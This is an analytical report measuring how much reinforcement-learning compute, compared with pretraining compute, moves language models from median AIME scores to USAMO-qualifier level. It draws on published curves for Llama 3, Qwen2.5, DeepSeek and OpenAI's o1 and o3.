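# How much reinforcement learning compute takes a language model from competent student to olympiad level

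## The question and how a width in compute is measured

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it in stages. The first and usually largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. That text includes mathematics and computer code, so the model learns a good deal of both before developers train it specifically to solve problems.

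In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a known numerical answer or a programming task with tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, the program marks them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the attempts that passed more likely. Nobody has to write worked solutions for the model to copy. The base model is the model as it stands when RL begins.

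The attempts usually contain a chain of thought, the working that the model writes out before its final answer. A reasoning model is one trained to write long chains. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the reasoning model o1, credits RL with teaching o1 to correct its mistakes and to try a different approach when the current one fails.

Engineers count compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) or in GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor chip). Total training compute is the sum of pretraining compute and RL compute. Inference compute is counted separately. The trained model uses it to answer questions, and the amount depends mostly on how many tokens the model writes while thinking. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) compares training compute to extra years of training for an employee, and inference compute to extra time on each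 task.

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a plot showing the model's score on a mathematics contest rising with RL compute, and other laboratories have since produced similar plots. The horizontal axes measure compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a 1,000-fold increase spans three orders of magnitude. The question is how many orders of magnitude it takes to move a model from scoring like a competent student to scoring like an olympiad contestant, and whether RL makes that improvement with less compute than pretraining does. A laboratory may be able to cover one order of magnitude by extending a training run, but five would probably require new data centres.

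To answer the question, we need two test scores, one representing a competent student (the lower line) and one representing an olympiad-level student (the upper line), and a rule for measuring the compute between them.

### The human lines on the AIME

Many of the curves use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a three-hour paper of 15 questions. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it and a blind guess is almost never right. Each correct answer earns one point, with no partial credit. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which organises the exam, invites at least the top 2.5% of scorers on the AMC 10, a school contest, and at least the top 5% on the AMC 12, its counterpart for older pupils.

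A provisional lower line of 5 out of 15, or 33%, is close to the middle of that field. The median was 4 on the 2022 and 2023 papers, 5 on both 2024 papers, and 6 on all four papers from 2025 and 2026. MAA's *2010 AIME I* gives the full distribution of scores for 6,528 students, who averaged 4.9 and whose median works out at 4. The lower line should therefore be 5 for the 2024 papers, on which OpenAI tested o1, and 6 (40%) for the 2025 and 2026 papers.

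"Competent" understates the ability of the median AIME participant, who has already beaten most of the pupils who sat the AMC, and those pupils mostly liked mathematics already. The average school-leaver would score at or near zero on the AIME, so a line at that level would not be a useful threshold for a model's curve to cross.

An invitation to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), the next round, is the natural marker for the upper line. A provisional line of 12 out of 15, or 80%, needs more checking, because no single AIME score earned an invitation. Up to 2025 the MAA ranked students by an index, which *2025 USAMO and USAJMO Thresholds Now Available* (MAA, 2025) defines as the AMC 12 score, out of 150, plus ten times the AIME score. The two scores are only loosely related. In the MAA's *2010 Composite AIME / AMC Matrix for All Participants*, nine students had a perfect 150 on the AMC,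 and their AIME scores ranged from 2 to 13.

Past cutoffs nevertheless narrow the range. *USAMO and USAJMO Qualification Cutoffs*, from the contest-training institute Areteem, lists four USAMO cutoffs for each year, one for each pairing of an AMC 12 version with an AIME version. Subtracting an assumed AMC 12 score from a cutoff, dividing by ten and rounding up gives the number of AIME questions a borderline qualifier had to answer correctly.

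| Year | USAMO cutoffs, lowest to highest | AIME score needed with 120 on the AMC 12 | AIME score needed with 135 on the AMC 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 233.5–235 | 12 | 10 |
| 2021 | 229.5–238 | 11–12 | 10–11 |
| 2022 | 203–227.5 | 9–11 | 7–10 |
| 2023 | 214.5–227 | 10–11 | 8–10 |
| 2024 | 220–248 | 10–13 | 9–12 |
| 2025 | 237–251.5 | 12–14 | 11–12 |

An AIME score of 12 is a fair figure for 2025 and slightly demanding for 2024, when the cutoffs for the two AIME papers differed a good deal. It would be too high for 2022 and 2023, when 10 was enough for many qualifiers. The upper line therefore stays at 12, with a band from 10 to 13 (67% to 87%) around it. In the 2010 figures, 10% of participants scored 10 or more and 3% scored 12 or more.

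The table stops at 2025 because the MAA then doubled the weight of the AIME in the index and released no cutoffs for 2026. MAA's *2026 USAMO and USAJMO Invitations Determined* (2026) reports that about the top 11% of participants were invited to the USAMO or its junior version, the USAJMO, and the MAA put the number of invited students at roughly 600. These figures are consistent with a cutoff somewhere in the band, but they don't determine where it is.

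OpenAI used the same marker in 2024, when it wrote that o1's best score, 13.9 out of 15, was above the USAMO cutoff and would place the model among the top 500 students in the country. Under the older rules, about 500 students in total reached the two olympiads each year, according to MAA's *AMC Policies*.

Qualifying for the USAMO is much easier than doing well in it. The exam has six problems over nine hours and requires proofs. Its best performers go on to a summer programme and further selection tests, after which the MAA picks the American team of at most six students for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The AIME requires only answers, so a student who finds the right number by spotting a pattern gets the same point as one who could justify every step. Even a perfect 15, which five students scored in 2010, therefore demonstrates less than IMO-level ability, and "olympiad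 level" on an AIME curve means the score of a student who qualifies for a national olympiad. Laboratories' results on olympiad proofs need separate treatment because they are marked differently.

Models are also tested under different conditions from students. Evaluators commonly pool the year's two papers. The UK Government's open evaluation *AIME 2026*, for example, has 30 problems and reports the share of answers that match numerically. If a model's true rate is near 50%, a single pass through 30 problems has a standard error of about nine percentage points, more than the gap between a 5 and a 6 on a student's paper. Repeated passes remove the luck in the model's attempts, but not the luck in which 30 problems the examiners set.

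The number of attempts matters even more. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. On the 2024 papers, o1 had a pass@1 of 74%, just under the upper line. Its score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer out of 64 attempts, and to 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. The 93% is the 13.9 that OpenAI compared with the cutoff. The same trained model can therefore score below or above the line, depending on its inference compute. Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, is more lenient still, because it counts any correct attempt, as if someone could always recognise the right answer. Scores along a training curve are comparable only if the rules for answering stay the same throughout.

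### The human lines on Codeforces

For programming, laboratories often report a rating on Codeforces, a website that hosts timed contests. Codeforces uses an Elo-type rating, as in chess, which rises when a contestant does better than expected from the contestants' ratings and falls when the contestant does worse.

OpenAI's announcement gives Codeforces ratings and human percentiles for several models. The older model GPT-4o was rated 808, at the 11th percentile; an early version of o1 was rated 1,258, at the 62nd; o1 itself was rated 1,673, at the 89th; and a version trained further on programming was rated 1,807, at the 93rd. These figures roughly match a count of about 89,000 active Codeforces users, defined as people who had entered at least six contests, including one in the past six months. Their median rating was 1,143. A rating of 1,900 was at the 94th percentile, 2,400 (the threshold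 for grandmaster) at the 99.2nd, and 3,000 at the 99.93rd.

The median gives a lower line of about 1,150. An upper line is harder to justify, because no Codeforces rating earns an invitation to a further round. OpenAI's results provide a rough link between ratings and olympiad performance. It also entered the model rated 1,807 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, the programming counterpart of the IMO, where the model finished at the 49th percentile of contestants under the contest's time and submission limits. Taken at face value, this places the middle of that field near 1,800. But the model generated many candidate programs for each problem, and a selection procedure picked the 50 that were submitted. OpenAI estimates that random selection would have reduced the score from 213 points to 156. A human with the same rating might do better or worse. An upper line of 1,900 seems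 reasonable for a contestant of olympiad standard, with 2,400 as a stricter alternative. Any width measured on Codeforces should be reported with the line used.

### Width

Call the compute at which a curve crosses the lower line C_lower, and the compute at which it crosses the upper line C_upper. The width is the number of orders of magnitude between them:

W = log10(C_upper / C_lower)

A width of 1 means reaching the upper line takes ten times as much compute as reaching the lower line, and a width of 3 means it takes a thousand times as much.

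Many of the published curves are roughly log-linear, which is to say that the score rises by a constant number of points for each tenfold increase in compute. If b is that number of points, the score at compute C is a + b × log10(C) for some constant a. Setting this equal to each line in turn and subtracting removes a, and leaves

W = (upper score − lower score) / b

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 20% on the AIME after 1,000 GPU-hours of training and gains 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute. It reaches 33.3% at about 4,640 GPU-hours and 80% at 1,000,000. The ratio is about 215, so the width is 2.33 orders of magnitude. The short formula, 46.7 points divided by 20, gives the same result. Raising the lower line from 5 questions to 6 reduces the width to 2.0. Moving the upper line across its band, from 10 questions to 13, increases the width from 1.67 to 2.67,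 or from a factor of 46 to a factor of 464. Reasonable uncertainty about what counts as olympiad level can therefore change the width by a full order of magnitude on this curve, or by half an order on a curve twice as steep.

A straight line on such a plot means that equal gains in score need equal multiples of compute, so Forethought warns against reading it as steady progress. In the example, the last 20 points before the upper line took 900,000 GPU-hours, and the 20 points before those took 90,000. Scores also stop at 100%, so over a long enough range the curve is S-shaped. Forethought finds that the middle of the curve is nearly straight from about 20% to about 80%, both in OpenAI's o1 results and in an experiment that let models try the same problems repeatedly. Both AIME lines fall within that range, but the upper one is right at its edge. If a curve starts to flatten before 80%, a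 width estimated from the slope of its middle will be too small, so it is safer to read the two crossing points directly off the curve.

Width measures only how steep the curve is. If a better algorithm reaches every point on the curve with a third of the compute, C_lower and C_upper fall by the same factor and W does not change. Forethought also distinguishes a leftward shift of the curve from a change in its slope, and rates the change in slope as better progress. Its example is alpha-beta pruning in game-playing programs, which halves the exponent in the compute needed to search ahead. That doubles the slope, and so it would halve the width. A small width therefore means that a method can get from the lower line to the upper line with a small multiple of the compute it has already used, even if both amounts are large.

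Because W comes from a ratio, the unit of compute cancels, and a plot in GPU-hours gives the same width as a plot in FLOP if the hardware runs at the same efficiency throughout. Many open reports use training steps, which are less reliable because RL can lengthen a model's chains of thought during training. A step with attempts of 10,000 tokens uses roughly ten times as much compute as a step with attempts of 1,000. If attempts get longer, a width in steps would therefore understate the width in FLOP.

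### RL compute or total compute

One can calculate the ratio using compute from the RL stage alone or from pretraining and RL together, and the two choices can give very different widths for the same run.

Take a laboratory that raises its RL compute from 1% of its pretraining compute to 100% of it. RL compute has grown a hundredfold, which is 2 orders of magnitude. Total training compute has gone from 1.01 times the pretraining figure to 2 times, and log10(2 / 1.01) is about 0.3. If the model crossed the lower line at the start of that stretch and the upper line at its end, the width is 2 by one count and 0.3 by the other. The size of the gap depends on how large RL already is:

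| RL compute as a share of pretraining compute | Increase in RL compute (orders of magnitude) | Increase in total training compute (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 1% | 2 | 0.004 |
| 1% to 100% | 2 | 0.30 |
| 100% to 10,000% | 2 | 1.70 |

While RL is a small fraction of total compute, the gains from scaling it up add little to the total. Once RL dominates, RL compute and total compute are nearly equal, so a tenfold increase in RL compute is nearly a tenfold increase in the total.

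Both counts have a proper use. Somebody who already has a base model and wants to know how much longer to train it should count RL compute, since the pretraining is already done. The choice is harder for somebody who asks whether RL crosses the human range faster than pretraining. A pretraining curve counts all the training the model has received since random initialization, whereas a curve over RL compute leaves out the stage in which the model learned to read and do algebra. Comparing the two widths without stating this difference makes RL look slow, because its width is 2 and pretraining's is 0.3, but it also hides how much the model had learned before the RL curve began.

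RL compute also starts from zero, which a logarithmic axis cannot show. The base model has a score before any RL, and the curve must flatten out at that score as RL compute approaches zero, so no RL curve can be log-linear over its whole range. If the base model already scores 40% on the AIME and the lower line is at 33%, the curve never crosses that line and the width is undefined.

Even where a crossing exists, it may fall before the first point on the plot. Imagine a run that reaches 80% after 10,000 GPU-hours of RL, from a base model that scores 30%. If the laboratory first tested the model at 10 GPU-hours and found 35%, the model crossed the 33% line somewhere between 0 and 10 hours, and the width is at least 3 orders of magnitude. If the first test came at 100 GPU-hours and found 42%, the same run would show only that the width is at least 2. The result therefore changes by an order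 of magnitude depending on when an engineer saved the first copy of the model. Counting total compute avoids starting from zero, because the total at the start of RL is the pretraining compute, but it produces the very small numbers in the first row of the table. It also still gives no crossing for a line that the base model has already passed.

### One run against many models

The points on the two kinds of curve also come from different sources. An RL curve normally follows checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at intervals during a single run. They all share the same number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the same base model and usually the same set of problems. Only the amount of practice increases along the curve. If the curve flattens, RL in general may have reached a limit, or this particular model may be too small or have used up its problems.

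A pretraining curve usually joins separately trained models of different sizes, each trained on a different amount of text. A developer with ten times the compute normally uses it for both a larger model and more text, so the curve is not bound by the limits of a single run. A laboratory can use this curve to decide how much bigger to make a model, whereas it would use an RL curve to decide how much longer to continue training one.

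Separate models can also differ in their methods, which improve over time, since the models often come from different years. Forethought cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, with substantial uncertainty. Over two years that is a factor of nine. If one model sits on the lower line and a model from two years later sits on the upper line with 100 times the compute, the raw width is 2. With the earlier methods, the second model would have needed about 900 times the first model's compute, and the width would have been close to 3. Checkpoints of one RL run are days or weeks apart and share one method, so their widths don't need this correction.

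## What pretraining alone achieved in contest mathematics and coding, 2020 to 2024

To compare RL with pretraining, we need a curve of test scores against pretraining compute for models that had no reasoning training. The published figures are good enough to draw one for the easier mathematics tests of the early 2020s, but not for the AIME, because the models of that period solved too few of its problems.

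### The tests before the AIME

OpenAI released GPT-3, one of the first very large language models, in 2020. Researchers tracked its successors' mathematical ability with two tests released in 2021, GSM8K and MATH. GSM8K contains school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. MATH contains school contest problems in five levels of difficulty, of which Level 5 is closest to the AIME.

Early progress depended on both the size of the model and the kind of text it was trained on. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) introduced Minerva, a set of models that Google made by further training PaLM on technical text. The version with 540 billion parameters did better than the version with 8 billion, even though it was trained on only 26 billion tokens of this text, compared with 164 billion for the smaller model.

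Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4, from 2023, solved 92% of GSM8K. Models took longer to do well on contest problems. On MATH Level 5, Epoch AI measured 21% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, 48% for GPT-4o in May 2024 and 67% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024. That month, OpenAI wrote that GSM8K and MATH no longer separated the leading models, and it used the AIME to demonstrate o1's ability.

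### The gain from ten times the compute

The effect of compute on scores is easier to measure within a family of models, because the developer trains several sizes with the same recipe and little changes between them except compute. Comparing the leading models cannot isolate this effect, since their developers changed methods from one model to the next and often kept the compute secret. Meta's Llama 3 is one such family, and the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes another, from Alibaba's Qwen Team.

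The usual estimate of pretraining compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter when the model processes it, and about four more when the training algorithm computes how to adjust the parameters. For Llama 3, the estimates below use 15 trillion tokens for the two smaller models and 15.6 trillion for the largest, as Epoch AI does. For Qwen2.5, they assume that every model size was trained on all 18 trillion tokens. The scores are for base models, before any further training.

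| Base model | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 57.2% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 83.7% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89.0% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 5.4 × 10^22 | 41.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.6 × 10^23 | 68.5% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.2 × 10^23 | 79.1% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.6 × 10^23 | 85.4% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.5 × 10^24 | 90.2% | 55.6% |
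| Qwen2.5 32B | 3.5 × 10^24 | 92.9% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.8 × 10^24 | 91.5% | 62.1% |

From the smallest Llama model to the largest, compute grows by 1.72 orders of magnitude and the MATH score rises by 33.5 points, or 19.5 points per order of magnitude. Qwen2.5 gains 42.6 points over 2.16 orders of magnitude, or 19.7 points per order. The two rates are closer than one would expect from companies that used different training text.

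Both curves flatten as compute grows. Qwen2.5 gains 26 points per order of magnitude up to the 7B model and 12 between the 7B and 72B models. Llama 3 gains 22 points per order of magnitude between its two smaller models and 16 between its two larger ones, although part of that flattening may come from the compute estimate. Meta's reported GPU-hours imply 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP for the 70B model, and Epoch AI uses 7.9 × 10^24 as a compromise. With Epoch AI's figure, the two Llama slopes become 20 and 18. GSM8K scores flatten much more sharply, from 28 points per order of magnitude to 7, because the larger models already solve most of the problems.

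Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, compared models from many developers and found a similar result. Scores on MATH Level 5 rose about 17 points for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute, with a lot of scatter. His data include some reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, so the slope does not reflect pretraining alone.

The family slopes are probably a little too steep. Meta chose 405 billion parameters as roughly the best size for its compute budget, but it trained the 8B model on the same amount of text, which is far more than the compute-optimal amount for a model that small. A larger model trained on less text could have matched the 8B model's scores with less compute. If Meta had chosen the best size at every budget, the curve would therefore rise more gently.

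### What data and test conditions change

Scores in the two families rise with compute at nearly the same average rate, but Qwen2.5 needs far less compute to reach a similar score. Qwen2.5 3B slightly outscores Llama 3 70B on MATH with about a nineteenth of the compute, and Qwen2.5 14B outscores Llama 3 405B with a twenty-fifth. The main reason is probably the training text. The Qwen Team added the training data from its specialised mathematics and coding models, along with synthetic problems and solutions that earlier Qwen models had written and a scoring model had filtered. The 6 × parameters × tokens formula leaves out the compute those helper models used.

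Successive Qwen generations differ in the same way. Qwen2 was trained on 7 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion, which raised compute by 0.41 orders of magnitude. At the average slope, that should add about 8 points on MATH, but the 72B model gained 11 and the 1.5B model gained 13. The slope between those two sizes fell only slightly, from 17.4 to 16.1 points per order of magnitude. Better data seems to have shifted the curve to the left without changing its width.

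A slope that mixes model families is unreliable because it depends heavily on which models are compared. A line from Llama 3 8B to Qwen2.5 72B rises by 40 points per order of magnitude, while a line from Qwen2.5 7B to Llama 3 405B rises by 2.4.

With enough specialised data, a small model can match a very large one. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) gives a MATH score of 25.1% for the 1.5B chat version of Qwen2 and 69.4% for Qwen2-Math, a mathematics version of the same size. The general 72B chat model scored 69.0%. These are all chat models, so training after pretraining also contributed to the gap.

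Test conditions matter less on MATH than on GSM8K. Evaluators usually show a base model a few solved examples before each problem, but laboratories choose different examples and extract the answer in different ways. For Mistral 7B, the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* lists 36.2% on GSM8K, whereas Meta's report lists 52.5%. Meta ran its own tests where it could and used the higher of its own result and the published one. With the Qwen Team's figures for the two smaller Llama models, the GSM8K slope between them falls from 28 to 24 points per order of magnitude, while the MATH slope rises only from 22 to 23.

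Test problems can also leak into the training text, where a model could memorise their answers. Meta searched for strings of words that appeared in both the tests and the training text, and flagged 41% of GSM8K and 1% of MATH. It estimated that the overlap raised Llama's GSM8K scores by at most 1.3 points and did not raise its MATH scores. Such a search can miss reworded problems, so some memorisation may remain, but it would have to be large to account for a slope of nearly 20 points.

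### The AIME and Codeforces in 2024

Success on MATH did not carry over to the AIME. In the comparison that accompanied o1, GPT-4o solved 60.3% of MATH but had a pass@1 of 9.3% on the 2024 AIME papers, or 1.4 questions out of 15. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 13.4%. The text of OpenAI's announcement gives 12%, or 1.8 questions, without explaining the difference. All three figures are far below the lower line of 5 questions.

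DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, tested a wider set of chat models for its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The compute estimates in the table come from Epoch AI. The DeepSeek models use only some of their parameters for each token, so Epoch AI counts only those.

| Chat model | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | AIME 2024, pass@1 | Codeforces percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6% | 17.5 |
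| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 16.7% | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.8 × 10^24 | 23.3% | 24.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 23.3% | 25.3 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | not disclosed | 9.3% | 23.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | not disclosed | 16.0% | 20.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 3 × 10^24 | 39.2% | 51.6 |

By September 2024, no model in these comparisons had reached even the lower line without reasoning training. The best scores were 23.3%, or 7 problems out of 30. Epoch AI similarly noted, in an article on how far reasoning training can scale, that leading models struggled with the AIME until late 2024. DeepSeek-V3 crossed the lower line that December, but it had help from a reasoning model.

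Even these scores partly reflect training done after pretraining. The Qwen Team trained its chat models on more than a million worked examples, and then on about 150,000 pairs of passing and failing attempts at problems in mathematics, coding and similar subjects. The second step is close to RL as defined here, but without the long chains of thought. Qwen2.5 72B scored 62.1% on MATH as a base model and 83.1% as a chat model. An AIME curve based on chat models therefore overstates what pretraining alone achieved.

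Programming shows a similar gap between exercises and contests. On HumanEval, a test of short programming exercises, Llama 3 rose from 37.2% at 8B to 61.0% at 405B, or about 14 points per tenfold increase in size. Each score has a margin of error of more than 7 points. Qwen2.5 barely improved, from 57.9% at 7B to 59.1% at 72B. In Codeforces contests, GPT-4o was rated 808, some 340 points below the lower line. DeepSeek placed the same model at about the 24th percentile and OpenAI at the 11th, so they must have measured differently, but both results are well below the median.

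We cannot use these Codeforces results to estimate how much compute separates one skill level from another. Llama 3.1 405B used five times the compute of Qwen2.5 72B and finished half a percentile higher, while DeepSeek-V2.5 beat both with much less compute than either.

### The extrapolated width

No uncontaminated model crossed either line on the AIME, so the pretraining width has to be extrapolated at both ends. The simplest approach is to divide the 46.7 points between the two lines by the slope from MATH.

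| Source of the slope | Points per order of magnitude | Implied AIME width |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 7B | 26.4 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, whole families | about 19.6 | 2.4 |
| Denain, many models on MATH Level 5 | 17 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3, 70B to 405B | 15.9 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 72B | 12.2 | 3.8 |

An S-shaped (logistic) curve gives the same middle value. On this curve, the log-odds of a correct answer rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. Going from 33.3% to 80% correct raises the log-odds by 2.08. Both families gain about 0.88 in log-odds per order of magnitude of compute from their smallest model to their largest, so that rise takes 2.08 / 0.88, or about 2.4, orders of magnitude.

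A reasonable range is 2 to 4 orders of magnitude, which widens to between 1.3 and 4.4 if the upper line can fall anywhere from 10 to 13 questions. The weakest assumption is that the AIME curve is as steep in its middle as the MATH curve. GPT-4o was already past the middle of the MATH curve when it was near the bottom of the AIME curve, so the AIME curve must start rising at a higher level of ability. The 2024 data don't show how steeply it would rise.

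Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* suggests a smaller width. It fits S-shaped curves to the scores of OpenAI's models against their pretraining compute, then estimates how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match its reasoning counterparts. Its central estimate is about ten times more, with a range from no increase to 100 times. GPT-4o was well below the lower line and o1 was close to the upper one, so on this estimate the width would be about 1 order of magnitude, and at most about 2. But the models in the fit come from different years, so the fit attributes some gains from better methods to compute. Epoch AI acknowledges that ignoring improvements in method could understate the advantage of reasoning training. Slopes from single model families avoid this problem, which is a reason to prefer the estimate of 2 to 4 orders of magnitude.

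Extrapolation over such distances can work. Meta predicted Llama 3 405B's score on a science test called ARC Challenge from training runs of no more than 10^22 FLOP, nearly four orders of magnitude less than the real run, and its prediction was only slightly too low. Meta first predicted the probability the model would assign to the correct answers, then converted that into a score with an S-shaped curve. It fitted the curve using its older Llama 2 models, whose scores were further up it. In September 2024, no comparable models scored in the upper half of the AIME's range.

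It is also unclear whether anyone could have done the training. If scores kept rising by 19.5 points with each tenfold increase in compute, a successor to Llama 3.1 405B would have needed about 3 × 10^28 FLOP to reach 80%, some 800 times as much as the original. For that much compute, Meta's formula for the optimal amount of text gives about 570 trillion tokens, compared with the 15.6 trillion used for the original. Epoch AI doubts that enough text exists for runs many orders of magnitude larger than those of 2025. Synthetic text could make up the shortfall, but it might also change how fast scores rise with compute.

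### Why later models do not extend the series

Measurements of base models from 2025 and 2026 can't cleanly replace the extrapolation, because those models may have trained on solutions written by reasoning models. Once a program has confirmed a solution's final answer, the chain of thought can serve as a worked example, and Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* points out that developers can use such examples to improve models that have no reasoning training of their own. This is called distillation: one model learns from text that another has written. The student's score then depends partly on the teacher's RL, but the student's pretraining total doesn't include the compute for that RL.

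DeepSeek-V3 is the clearest case, because DeepSeek partly distilled it from an early version of its reasoning model R1, according to Epoch AI. It scored 39.2% on AIME, 16 points higher than Llama 3.1 405B, with about a thirteenth of the compute. Because of the distillation, this score doesn't show that pretraining alone crossed the lower line or became that much more efficient. For the version of xAI's Grok-3 without reasoning training, the evidence is only circumstantial. Epoch AI infers from its good score on the 2025 AIME that it learned from the outputs of reasoning models.

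Reasoning traces can also get into a base model without a deliberate decision to distil. People post the outputs of reasoning models online, where web crawlers can collect them for pretraining. Developers may also include traces in mid-training, a late part of pretraining that uses selected material. Microsoft has since removed AI-written text from pretraining data, but few laboratories publish enough about their text to show how much of it reasoning models wrote. Without that information, a high AIME score from a 2025 base model could be due to pretraining compute or to another developer's RL.

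Recent models without reasoning training have improved more slowly than those with it. Epoch AI found fairly slow gains among them on *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025*, a set of 45 AIME-style questions written by students in an olympiad training programme, and reasoning models were well ahead. Epoch AI also reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Some of those 6 points may come from reasoning traces. The index measures progress per year and covers much more than mathematics, so it cannot be used to calculate an AIME slope or to narrow the range of 2 to 4 orders of magnitude.

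## OpenAI's curves for o1 and o3, September 2024 to April 2025

Unlike the extrapolated pretraining curve, OpenAI's plots for o1 and its successor, o3, cover the full range between the two AIME lines. The RL width on these plots is about 3 orders of magnitude. OpenAI printed few numbers on them, so this estimate depends on where people outside OpenAI judged the points to lie and on an argument about what the horizontal axis measures.

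### The two panels for o1

OpenAI announced o1 with two scatter plots side by side. Both plot pass@1 accuracy on the AIME against compute on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy rises with training compute in the left plot and with the compute the model uses to answer in the right plot.

The horizontal axes have no numbers, but they are logarithmic, so their tick marks repeat the same uneven spacing for each factor of ten. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), counts almost exactly two factors of ten in each panel. He also reproduces a later OpenAI version of the figure that gives relative compute and confirms the count.

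Equal lengths on the two axes don't mean equal amounts of compute. A commenter on *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model, but not on each answer.

Scores in the left panel range from about 33% to about 66%, below the 74%, 83% and 93% that OpenAI reported for the finished o1 with one, 64 and 1,000 samples per problem. OpenAI obtained those higher scores at the maximum setting for test-time compute, so the points in the panel may come from models that used less of it.

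OpenAI also reported scores for o1-preview, the early version it released in September 2024. Its pass@1 was 44.6%, and majority voting raised that to 56.7%. Voting added 12 points for o1-preview and 9 for o1. Because voting helps the weaker model slightly more, it makes the curve a little shallower and the width a little larger.

### The o3 plot and its axis

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. The launch video includes a plot of AIME scores against training compute for o1 and o3. By Ord's reading, o1's points cover three orders of magnitude of compute and o3's points cover one more, with scores rising from about 26% to 88%. The final o3 used ten times as much compute as the final o1.

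The presenters did not say which compute they plotted. If it was total training compute, the plot would include pretraining in the model's rise from below the lower line to above the upper line, and it could be compared directly with a pretraining curve. Epoch AI argues that the axis almost certainly shows RL compute alone. The earliest o1 point, with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, is already at about 25%, and a model trained on so little total compute would be very poor at the AIME.

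The pretraining figures support this argument. Ord assumes that models like these used about 10^25 FLOP of pretraining compute. A ten-thousandth of that is 10^21 FLOP, about a fiftieth of what the Qwen Team used for its smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B. Llama 3.1 405B used 38,000 times as much as that ten-thousandth and scored only 23.3% on the 2024 AIME. Even if o3's total had been 100 times Ord's figure, the earliest point would represent a model with less pretraining compute than Qwen2.5 1.5B.

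Epoch AI adds that if the curve showed total compute, OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with most of the pretraining left out. A lab would have little reason to do that, but it would normally save checkpoints during RL.

OpenAI's own wording supports the same conclusion. The o1 announcement equates "train-time compute" with reinforcement learning. *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) describes o3 as the result of repeating the scaling path of pretraining in RL, with another order of magnitude of training compute. In December 2024, the OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese had also attributed o3's improvement over o1 to more RL, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*. The remaining doubt is how OpenAI counts RL compute, for example whether it includes the compute for generating the attempts as well as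 for updating the model.

OpenAI's other o3 scores do not belong on this curve. In his live notes on the December announcement, Simon Willison recorded AIME 2024 scores of 56.7% for o1-preview, 83.3% for o1 and 96.7% for o3. The first two are the majority-vote scores from September, so the o3 score probably combines multiple samples too. OpenAI also reported 98.4% for o3 on the 2025 AIME when the model could run Python, and warned against comparing that figure with scores from models without tools.

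### From slopes to widths

The curve in the o1 panel rises 33 points over two orders of magnitude of compute, or 16.5 points per order. The provisional lines are 46.7 points apart, so at that rate the gap between them spans 2.8 orders, a factor of about 670. The curve starts almost exactly at the lower line but ends 14 points below the upper one, so about the last 0.85 of those orders is extrapolated.

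The o3 plot crosses both lines, rising 62 points over four orders of magnitude of compute, or 15.5 points per order. A straight line with that slope reaches 33.3% at about 3 times the compute of the earliest point and 80% at about 3,000 times. The ratio is roughly 1,000, so the width is 3.0. The line reaches 80% about halfway between the final o1 and the final o3 on the logarithmic axis. At the final o1, it is at 72.5%, close to the model's reported pass@1 of 74.4%.

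Changing the lines affects the width more than choosing between the two slopes does. Ord says the o3 plot uses another version of the AIME but doesn't give the year. If OpenAI used the 2025 exams, the lower line should be at 6 questions instead of 5, which would reduce the width by about 0.4.

| Lower line to upper line | Width from the o1 panel (16.5 points per order) | Width from the o3 plot (15.5 points per order) |
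|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 questions | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 to 12 questions | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 5 to 13 questions | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 6 to 10 questions | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 6 to 12 questions | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 6 to 13 questions | 2.8 | 3.0 |

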